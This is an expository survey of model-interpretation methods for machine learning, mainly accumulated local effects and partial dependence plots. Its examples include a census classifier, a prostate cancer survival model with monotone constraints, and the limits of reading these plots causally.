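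In the second simulation, Apley added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted a neural network with ten hidden units, then repeated the procedure 50 times with new data. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ between 0.965 and 0.975, compared with a theoretical value of 0.972. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time. Many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful, and an analyst could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy scores.

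Both rules are additive, which favours ALE. They show that ALE can recover a correct curve from a model that extrapolates badly, but not how it behaves when correlated features interact.

### The census classifier

The census data describe 30,162 people with 12 features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Apley trained 6,000 boosted trees and plotted the log-odds of an income above $50,000.

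According to the ALE curves, the log-odds rise with age until about 50 and then decline. They rise with every level of education, most steeply at the steps from an associate's degree to a bachelor's, then to a master's, and then to a professional degree or doctorate. They also rise with working hours up to about 50 a week, especially between 30 and 50.

The PDPs were nearly identical to the ALE curves, probably because age, education and working hours are too weakly related for unrealistic combinations of them to affect the PDPs much. For this classifier, the advantage of ALE was speed. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds on a laptop, while each PDP took about 9 minutes.

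ALE needs two predictions per person, however many intervals there are, or about 60,000 in total. A PDP needs one prediction per person at every grid value, or about 3 million for the 100 values used here. For two features, ALE needs four predictions per person, and a PDP with $K$ values per feature needs $K^2$. The ALE plot for age and working hours took 15 seconds with 50 intervals per feature. The PDP took 35 minutes with only 20 values per feature, and would have taken over three and a half hours with 50.

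Fast exact methods for PDPs, such as WOODELF++, have since removed much of this advantage for boosted trees. The advantage remains for neural networks and other models that those methods cannot handle.

### Reading the plot for age and working hours

To plot an interaction, ALE divides the plane into rectangular cells and predicts each person's log-odds at the four corners of their cell. It then calculates how much the effect of crossing the cell in one direction changes between the two opposite sides:

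$$\left[f(\text{older, more hours}) - f(\text{younger, more hours})\right] - \left[f(\text{older, fewer hours}) - f(\text{younger, fewer hours})\right].$$

After averaging within cells and adding up, the method subtracts the main effects of both features, so that only the interaction remains.

In the census plot, an increase from 35 to 80 hours a week raises the interaction value by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and lowers it by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. The plot leaves out the main effect of working hours. With that effect added back, the log-odds for 75-year-olds rise by about 0.6. Apley therefore warns against reading the plot as a prediction that 75-year-olds who work longer are less likely to have a high income.

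The main effect must therefore be about 1.1, and the total effect for 25-year-olds is about 1.4. The longer week multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of a high income by about four at age 25 and by a little less than two at age 75.

Black rectangles in the plot mark cells that contain nobody. Calculating the average difference in an empty cell would require dividing by zero, so the software fills in a value from elsewhere. Cells further up and to the right also depend on that filled-in value, because the calculation adds up all the cells before them. A reader should therefore distrust both a large group of black cells and the area beyond it.

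### A single curve still hides differences

ALE averages over people, so opposing effects can cancel as they do in a PDP. In Goldstein and colleagues' first simulation, the ALE curve for $X_2$ is flat too, because rising and falling slopes are equally common in every interval.

One remedy is to show how much the differences vary within each interval. *RHALE*, a 2023 extension of ALE, does this by estimating the standard deviation of the local effects as well as their average. It recovers some of what ICE curves show, but does not follow individual cases across the range.

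A related problem is that different parts of an ALE curve come from different people. In the example with four people, the curve rises by 1.3 between 20 and 60 hours, but A and B supply the first part and C and D the second, so nobody's prediction was calculated at both 20 and 60 hours. If the features interact, the total of 1.3 may not match the change in any of the four people's predictions.

### How many intervals?

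With 500 cases and 50 intervals, each average uses about ten cases, whereas a PDP uses all 500 at every grid value. An error in one interval also shifts all of the curve to the right of that interval. Wide intervals reduce this noise, but they hide changes within an interval and move cases further from their real values.

*RHALE* shows that, in a simulation with 500 cases, narrow intervals of equal width gave poor estimates because they held too few cases. Its method chooses the widths from the data, merging stretches where the effect is constant and using narrow intervals where the effect changes quickly. This method did better than every fixed width in the comparison.

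Heiß and colleagues also found that the accuracy of ALE depends heavily on sample size, which affects whether to calculate the curve on training data or held-out data. Held-out data are better in theory, but in their simulations the bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger sample usually mattered more. Cross-validation uses all the cases without evaluating a model on its own training data, and it reduced the variation between fitted models.

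*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) fits a random forest on four fifths of the data, calculates ALE on the remaining fifth, and combines the results after five rounds. It then summarises each curve by the difference between its values at the feature's 90th and 10th percentiles. This works for curves that only rise or only fall, but the difference could be close to zero for a U-shaped curve.

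Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, object that ALE accumulates numerical errors and is sensitive near points where the slope jumps. This matters less if the model is additive in the chosen feature, because all the cases in an interval then have the same difference, and the sum gives the exact change between any two interval ends, whatever the widths. The errors arise mainly when the feature interacts with others, because the result then depends on which cases fall in each interval.

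### The product of two correlated features

For a model that predicts $x_1x_2$ from two normal features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the PDPs are flat whatever the correlation $\rho$, but the ALE curves are not. The ICE curves for $x_1$ have slope $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among cases with $X_1 = x_1$. Adding up these slopes and centring gives

$$\mathrm{ALE}(x_1) = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1^2 - 1\right).$$

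Apley's 2016 preprint gives twice this value, but integrating $\rho x_1$ produces a factor of 1/2. When the correlation is positive, the ALE curve is U-shaped, although no case has a U-shaped ICE curve. The ALE curve has this shape because cases with a high $x_1$ mostly have rising ICE lines and cases with a low $x_1$ mostly have falling ones.

Apley considers the U-shaped curve arguably more revealing than the flat PDP, but calls the debate largely academic because nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction. The U-shaped curve describes the predictions for real cases well. At a correlation of 0.85, the ALE curves for the two features together reproduce about 96% of the variation in the predictions, about as much as SHAP curves do.

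The drawback is that little of the interaction remains in the ALE interaction plot. What remains has a variance of $(1-\rho^2)^2$, or about 4% of the total variance at this correlation. The model's predictions are close to additive for typical cases but not for a case with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so a reader of the plot might wrongly conclude that the whole model is almost additive.

### Grömping's case against ALE

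The U-shaped curve is the main reason why Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, calls ALE plots defective. The argument is that ALE makes the same mistake with slopes that a marginal plot makes with predictions: it lets a correlated feature influence the curve. Grömping illustrates this with the rule

$$Y = 200 + X_1 - 0.5X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

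where $X_1$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $X_2$ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The PDP for $X_2$ has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve grows from 0.14 at $X_2 = 40$ to 0.86 at $X_2 = 60$.

Both curves are correct, but they measure different things. ALE shows how the prediction responds to a small change in $X_2$ among the cases found at each value, while the PDP shows the response averaged over all cases. For example, cases with $X_2 = 60$ have an average $X_1$ of 13.6, so the rule gives them an average slope of $-0.5 + 1.36 = 0.86$. An analyst who wants the effect of $X_2$ with the mix of other features held constant needs the PDP, if the model is right in the corners of the feature space.

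Random forests are often inaccurate in regions without training data. Grömping trained two forests on 2,000 simulated cases in which the two features had a correlation of −0.9. One forest considered a single random feature at each split, and the other considered both. Each had an $R^2$ of 95.3% on the training data. But over a grid that included the corners where there were no data, their mean squared errors against the rule used to simulate the data were 336 and 133, respectively, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model.

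For the first forest, the PDP for $X_2$ was almost flat. Each ICE curve rose slightly near its real case and fell elsewhere, and at every value the falling parts outnumbered the rising ones. ALE picked up only the rising parts, so its slope was roughly right in the middle of the range, but it wrongly fell slightly towards both ends. Grömping acknowledges that ALE did better here in the middle, but is not confident that it always estimates something reasonable.

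### Stratified PDPs

Grömping proposes keeping the PDP but grouping the cases by a feature strongly correlated with the plotted one. The analyst averages the ICE curves within each group and draws each average only over the range of values that occurs in that group. This removes many unrealistic combinations and can also reveal an interaction.

For the first forest, Grömping divided the cases into quarters by $X_1$. The curves for $X_2$ rose in the upper three quarters and fell slightly in the lowest. Under the rule, the average slope in the lowest quarter is about 0.25, so that curve should have risen too. Stratifying reduced the forest's error but did not eliminate it.

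The example with real data uses a forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 car models. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Grömping divided the cars into fifths by horsepower and found that predicted miles per gallon fell as displacement rose in every group. The drop was steepest among the least powerful cars and very slight among the most powerful.

For a stratified PDP, the analyst has to choose the feature that defines the groups, whereas REPID and GADGET search for it. Those methods look for groups with similar curves, while a stratified PDP is mainly meant to stay within the data. One set of groups may not be enough when several features are correlated. Grömping thinks it was probably enough for the cars because horsepower is also correlated with weight and number of cylinders.

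Grömping does find one use for ALE, which is to approximate the PDP with much less computation. The analyst shuffles the plotted feature among the cases before calculating ALE, which removes its correlations with the other features. The result then depends on the same unrealistic combinations as the PDP.

### Importance scores built on ALE

The variance of an ALE curve measures the strength of a feature's main effect, but it is zero when opposing effects cancel. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, December 2025) proposes a second score that includes interactions. This score is the variance over many separate curves, called paths, each made by joining individual differences from neighbouring intervals instead of averaging the differences within each interval. The second score equals the first if the model is additive in the feature, and is larger otherwise.

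The simplest version joins the smallest difference from each interval into one path, the second smallest into the next, and so on. In the simulation with slopes of −5 and 5, half of the paths would fall and half would rise. The main effect score for $X_2$ would be 0 and the total score about 8.3, which is the true variance of the part of the rule that involves $X_2$.

This version gives features scores that are too high when a model's predictions are jagged, because sorting the differences turns random noise into consistently rising and falling paths. A second version joins differences from cases with similar values of the other features, so much of the noise cancels along each path. In a random forest trained on 10,000 simulated cases, the square root of the total score for an irrelevant feature was 0.213 with the first version and 0.041 with the second.

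Zhu and Apley also repeated the simulation with $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$, using 100 neural networks. The correct scores, again as square roots, are about 0.29 for $X_1$ and 0.30 for $X_2$. Scores based on interventional Shapley values were close to these on average, but in the worst network they were 0.689 and 0.005. The worst pair of ALE scores was 0.202 and 0.379. ALE was much more stable, but an analyst who had only the network with the worst ALE scores would still have thought $X_2$ nearly twice as important as $X_1$.

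For a neural network that predicts the logarithm of hourly bike rentals, the square root of the main effect score for working days was only 0.09, but the square root of the total score was 0.56, the second highest of ten features. The ALE interaction plots showed pronounced morning and evening peaks on working days that disappear on other days. These peaks shift rentals between hours and hardly affect the daily average, so the main effect is small.

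### Does ALE still extrapolate?

Apley writes that ALE plots do not require extrapolation. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* says more cautiously that ALE "limits" the use of poorly represented combinations. The second description is more accurate because moving a case to the end of its interval still produces an artificial case.

Wider intervals can make the invented cases less realistic. In Apley's diagonal simulation, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 50 intervals, a case moves by about 0.02 at most and stays among the data. With five, it can move by almost 0.2, or nearly three standard deviations. Intervals with equal numbers of cases are widest where data are sparse, so the largest moves occur where the model is least reliable.

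A feature with two values has only one step, and ALE has to move every case across it. For a feature such as pregnancy, ALE would create the same pregnant men as a PDP. As Grömping points out, adding up from left to right also requires an order, so somebody has to choose one for features with several unordered categories, such as occupation in the census data.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, include ALE among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, but note that its invented cases stay close to real ones. They propose two importance scores that use only these nearby cases. The first is half the average squared difference across the intervals. This score depends strongly on the grid. For a straight line with slope $\beta$ on a range from 0 to 1, it is $\beta^2/(2K^2)$ with $K$ equal intervals, so ten times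 as many intervals make it a hundred times smaller. The second score avoids this dependence by dividing each difference by the width of its interval before squaring.

They tested both scores on Hooker and Mentch's simulation with ten features, two of which have a correlation of 0.9. The second score gave these two the same importance as three other features with the same coefficient. The first score was far from the values they regard as correct, and they conclude that extrapolation still affects it. This is weak evidence, because those values measure only what a feature adds beyond the others. Correlation alone therefore reduces the value for the two features from 0.167 to 0.033. The first score measures something else and would differ from these values even with a perfect model.

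Borgonovo and colleagues also restrict the shuffling used for permutation importance. They convert every feature to a normal distribution, predict the chosen feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. If the features are jointly normal after the first conversion (a Gaussian copula), the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones.

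On the Boston housing data, this reduced the importance of one zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72 in a linear regression with products of features. Ordinary SHAP calculations for one home had included a predicted value of about −1,000, although the home was worth 8.8 and the average was 22.5. Linear models extrapolate safely in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, but product terms can make them extrapolate much worse than a forest, whose predictions cannot fall outside the range of the training outcomes.

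Zhu and Apley reject restricted shuffling as a measure of importance because it gives a feature a low score whenever other features can replace it. They want a feature with a coefficient of 1 to keep the same score regardless of its correlations, in case someone later changes it independently of the others. Borgonovo and colleagues instead want to know what information only a given feature supplies. A feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with another can have a large effect on the model's output and supply almost no information of its own.

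## A prostate cancer survival classifier: implausible curves and causal reading

The curves for the census classifier looked sensible, but an effect curve can also contradict what experts know. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found several such curves in a classifier that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. The data cover 85,432 US patients who had surgery or radiation therapy after a diagnosis in 2004 or 2005. About 75% of them survived the ten years. Vallon and colleagues trained boosted trees with 23 features on 68,345 patients and kept the other 17,087 for testing.

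The classifier had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.77. This means that 77% of the time, it gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Three of the PDPs were for tumour stage (the extent of the original tumour), PSA (a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise with prostate cancer) and the secondary Gleason pattern (a grade for how abnormal part of the tumour looks under a microscope). Clinicians expect survival to fall or stay the same as any of these increases. None of the three PDPs was monotone, meaning that each rose in some places and fell in others, and some parts were erratic.

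The curves rose even at values that many training patients had, so a shortage of patients at particular values cannot explain all the rises. Unusual combinations of values may still contribute. For example, the calculation changes the tumour stage but leaves the stage group fixed, although the stage group summarises the tumour's stage and spread. Some invented patients therefore have an advanced tumour and an early stage group.

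### Forcing the curves to fall

Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival if the others stayed the same. They used the majority answers and a further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features, including age and the three above, for which predicted survival should never rise as the feature increases. They then retrained the model with this rule as a constraint.

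The constraint applies to the prediction for any fixed values of the other features, so every ICE curve must be monotone, even in regions without data. This is stricter than requiring only the PDP to be monotone. The constrained model also had an AUC of 0.77. Its three PDPs no longer rose anywhere and were much smoother.

Vallon and colleagues tested whether the constraint ever reduced accuracy by training both models on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients and about as well with more. When the constraints were reversed, so that predicted survival could never fall as these features increased, the model did significantly worse at every size.

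The data therefore support the general decline, and the rises in the original curves did not noticeably improve the predictions. This is some evidence that the rises do not reflect a real pattern. But the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a rise that affects few patients, or shifts their probabilities slightly, would hardly change it.

Once the model is constrained, a falling curve is no longer evidence that survival falls in the data, because the model can produce only falling curves. To check the clinicians' expectations, an analyst has to look at the unconstrained model.

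Clinicians found the difference between the models harder to see for single patients. Six clinicians compared explanations from constrained and unconstrained models, trained on 400 patients each, for 216 patients in total. Each explanation was a bar chart of the five most important SHAP values. The clinicians preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two models' SHAP values differed more (p = 0.031). Only one clinician reviewed each patient's explanations, so the study could not measure how much clinicians disagree.

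### Would the curve look the same after a refit?

A model trained on a different sample of patients might not have the same rises. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* shows this with an example where the outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature has no effect. A random forest trained on 100 cases still gave the tenth feature a sloping PDP, and ten forests trained on new samples gave visibly different curves.

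Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, separate this variation from other errors. Let $\mathrm{PD}^*(x)$ be the curve of the true relationship and $\mathrm{PD}(x)$ the curve of a trained model. Over all the training sets that an analyst might have drawn,

$$E\left[(\mathrm{PD}(x) - \mathrm{PD}^*(x))^2\right] = \left(E[\mathrm{PD}(x)] - \mathrm{PD}^*(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{PD}(x)).$$

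The first term on the right is bias, which remains no matter how often the analyst refits the model. The second is the variation between refits. Averaging the PDP over a limited number of cases adds further error.

The prostate PDPs have bands of two standard errors around the average, but these bands cover only the error from averaging over a limited number of test patients. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can be at most 0.5. With 17,087 test patients, the band can therefore extend at most 0.008 above and below the curve. It would be this narrow even if another training sample would have moved the curve by 0.05. The plotted curves come from a single run. The 300 refits at each sample size could have shown whether the rises recur, but Vallon and colleagues used them to compare accuracy and the distance between the two models.

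Molnar and colleagues recommend averaging the PDPs of about 15 refits. When all the refits draw on the same data, their training sets overlap, and the spread of the curves understates the uncertainty. With $m$ refits, $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ held-out cases in each, the corrected standard error is

$$s(x)\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}},$$

where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the curves at $x$. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the data for training, this is about three times the uncorrected value. In simulations with random forests, nominal 95% intervals from bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement) contained the average curve over all possible refits only 38% to 39% of the time. The correction raised this to 86% or 87%. More refits do not add new patients, and beyond about 20 the intervals became too narrow again.

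Another check is to compare different kinds of model. In the prostate study, a neural network and boosted trees gave very different curves for cancer stage, though both were non-monotone. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws PDPs for many models of nearly equal accuracy and treats regions where they diverge as a sign that the data do not determine the curve there. Agreement can also vary along a curve, as in the buildings example from *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, where the confidence band widens after a sharp drop in the PDP.

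*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* also calls agreement between models strong evidence that an effect exists in the phenomenon itself. This claim is too strong, because models can make the same error, as Hooker and Mentch's forests did.

### When the pattern is in the data

Testing the model on held-out patients can show whether it has merely learned noise. In a simulation from *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a random forest with a low error on its training data and a much higher error on new data had jagged PDPs. A support vector machine with low errors on both the training data and new data had the curves closest to the truth.

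An analyst can check a particular rise in a curve by comparing actual survival among held-out patients on either side of it, after matching them on the other features. Even with 1,000 patients in each group and survival around 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a rise of 2 points.

If the rise does appear in new patients, it may still come from how patients entered the data. Vallon and colleagues kept every patient who died within ten years of treatment, but kept survivors only if their records covered the full ten years. Suppose that survival is 80% at one tumour stage and 75% at the next, with 100 patients at each, and that hospitals lose contact with half of the survivors at the earlier stage and none at the later one. The data then contain these patients:

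| | Survivors | Deaths | Apparent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Later stage | 75 | 25 | 75% |

Survival now seems to rise with stage. This false rise would also appear in refitted models and in held-out patients from the same records. To detect the error, an analyst would have to compare the share of patients lost to follow-up at each stage. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias and found that their filters left a somewhat healthier group, but they don't link this bias to the shape of the curves.

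Another possible cause is confounding, where something else affects both the feature and the outcome. For example, if patients in poor general health see doctors more often, their tumours may be found earlier, and early tumours would then be associated with deaths from other illnesses. The model's comorbidity score, which counts other diseases, may only partly capture general health. If the rise disappears in curves for patients without other diseases, confounding by general health becomes more likely.

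Treatment can also make a high-risk group look low-risk. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) cites a model of death from pneumonia that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals sent these patients directly to intensive care, where better care lowered their death rate. The prediction was right for patients who would receive that care, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would put them in danger.

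The natural check is to plot separate curves for patients in intensive care and on ordinary wards, but if every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the ordinary-ward curve would be extrapolation for asthmatic patients. Constraining the model so that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk wouldn't solve this either. The best fit to the records would then probably give asthma no effect, which still understates the danger to asthmatic patients without intensive care.

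A rise that passes all these checks may be real. Checking for it in records from other hospitals, where doctors select and treat patients differently, would be a stronger test than another refit on the same records.

### When a PDP shows cause and effect

A doctor deciding on a treatment needs to know what would happen if the treatment changed, and an accurate prediction may not answer that. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives an example with five features, only two of which cause the outcome. A linear model explained 94% of the variance and gave all five features coefficients of about the same size. Their PDPs would therefore be about equally steep, even though three of the features have no effect on the outcome.

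Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for the PDP is the same as one that Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for estimating causal effects, known as back-door adjustment:

$$E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x)] = \int E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, p(z)\, dz.$$

The left side is the average outcome if somebody set $X$ to $x$ for everyone. If the trained model $f(x, z)$ equals the expected outcome at each combination of features, the right side is the PDP. The two sides are equal under two conditions:

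1. None of the other features $Z$ is a consequence of $X$.
2. The other features block every back-door path, a chain of causes that links $X$ to the outcome through an arrow into $X$. Roughly, they have to account for all confounding.

Adding features does not always help meet the second condition. Suppose a high income and a genetic risk are unrelated, but each makes a patient more likely to join a screening programme. Among patients who joined, those with a low income are more likely to have the genetic risk, since something other than income probably led them to join. Holding a common consequence fixed can therefore link its causes and introduce new confounding.

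The first condition is easy to violate because most predictive models include every feature that improves accuracy. In an invented trial, a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. A randomly chosen half of the patients receive it. The risk of a stroke is 0.05 with normal blood pressure and 0.15 with high blood pressure.

| | Share with high blood pressure | Actual risk of stroke | PDP for the drug |
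|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Drug | 20% | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The drug lowers the risk by 0.04. A perfect model with both features would predict $0.05 + 0.10 \times (\text{high blood pressure})$, which does not depend on the drug once blood pressure is known. So every ICE curve for the drug is flat, and the PDP is flat at 0.09 because 40% of all patients have high blood pressure. Someone who read the PDP causally would conclude that the drug doesn't work. Without blood pressure in the model, the PDP would show the correct effect.

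The prostate PDPs violate the first condition too. A more advanced tumour changes the stage group and influences which treatment doctors choose, and both are among the 23 features. The PSA curve has a further problem. A high PSA level is mainly a sign of the disease, so lowering it without treating the tumour probably would not prolong life, however steep the curve.

Sometimes an analyst wants to exclude the part of a feature's effect that runs through other features. In the Boston housing data, home values rise with distance from the city's employment centres. But in Zhao and Hastie's ICE curves from a random forest, predicted values fall with distance, mainly for districts very close to the centres. They interpret this fall as a direct effect of distance, meaning that buyers pay more to live near the centre when crime and other conditions are equal. The rise in the raw data also includes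 indirect effects, such as that of higher crime in the city.

Zhao and Hastie assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features remove all confounding. The PDPs of three kinds of model suggest that home values hardly change with nitrogen oxide concentration until it reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where home values drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some confounding remains.

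They conclude that a causal reading needs an accurate model and knowledge of the causal structure, and that the plots should not replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study. The model must also predict accurately for the invented cases, so a region with no data can make the causal reading wrong even when both conditions hold.

### What would happen to one patient

Zhao and Hastie consider the name "individual conditional expectation" (ICE) potentially misleading because, even with a perfect model, an ICE curve is a conditional expectation of the outcome only if the varied feature does not affect any of the others. The curve may therefore not show what would happen to a single patient if that feature changed, even though it seems to.

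The model also has to be right for that patient's combination of features at every value on the curve. A PDP averages over patients, so errors for different patients can cancel.

Even if all this holds, the curve describes an average over patients with the same recorded features. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) distinguishes this average effect from the effect on one person, which nobody can observe because each person receives only one treatment. The crossing lines in the depression trial are averages of this kind.

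Suppose 100 patients have identical features, and 50 of them would survive on treatment A and 60 on treatment B. A correct ICE curve for each patient rises from 0.5 to 0.6. B might save ten patients and harm nobody, or it might save all 50 who would have died on A and kill 40 who would have lived. The curve is the same in both cases, and a randomised trial could not distinguish them.

The difference matters when a patient has already survived on A and asks whether they would also have survived on B. In the first case, the chance of survival on B is 100%. In the second, it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The ICE curve gives 60% in both cases because it does not use the patient's actual outcome.

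*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that such questions require strictly stronger assumptions than questions about an intervention's average effect. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* makes one such assumption explicit by specifying how a person's outcomes under the two treatments depend on each other. Its experiments show that using the actual outcome can make predictions substantially more accurate. But no data can directly confirm the assumed dependence, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

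### Training a model to match a known curve

Vallon and colleagues specified only the direction of each effect. Sometimes experts know more, such as that concrete gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use this kind of knowledge while a neural network is learning. The network minimises

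$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i, z_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\mathrm{PD}(x_j) - h(x_j)\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the expected curve and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to the prediction error. If experts know only the shape of $h$, the training alternates between fitting the network and adjusting the height and scale of the curve. The $M$ points can be observed values of the feature or an evenly spaced grid, which can extend beyond the training data.

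Claes and colleagues tested this only on regression problems. In one simulation with correlated features, constrained networks trained on 50 cases predicted about as well as unconstrained networks trained on 300. For the concrete data, they trained some networks only on samples up to 15 days old and tested them on older ones. The unconstrained networks did poorly, but networks with a logarithmic constraint on the full grid did almost as well as when trained on all ages. Applying the constraint only at the observed ages helped little, and with the smallest training sets it made predictions worse.

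The constraint made almost no difference for two features with linear effects in a test formula similar to the one with the sine, because the unconstrained network had already learned their joint PDP well even with 50 training cases. On the concrete data with all ages, the constraint's advantage disappeared once the networks had enough training samples.

Claes and colleagues also tested a wrong shape for concrete by giving the networks a square root instead of a logarithm. Within the range of the training data, this removed the benefit. For older concrete, the square root still helped almost as much as the logarithm, probably because both curves keep rising, but more and more slowly. The reversed constraints in the prostate study suggest that a shape with the wrong direction could do much more harm.

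Unlike the monotone constraint, this method controls only the average of the ICE curves, so opposing curves can still cancel out. For this reason, Claes and colleagues propose constraining the ICE curves themselves in future work, though experts would then have to know how the effect differs between cases.
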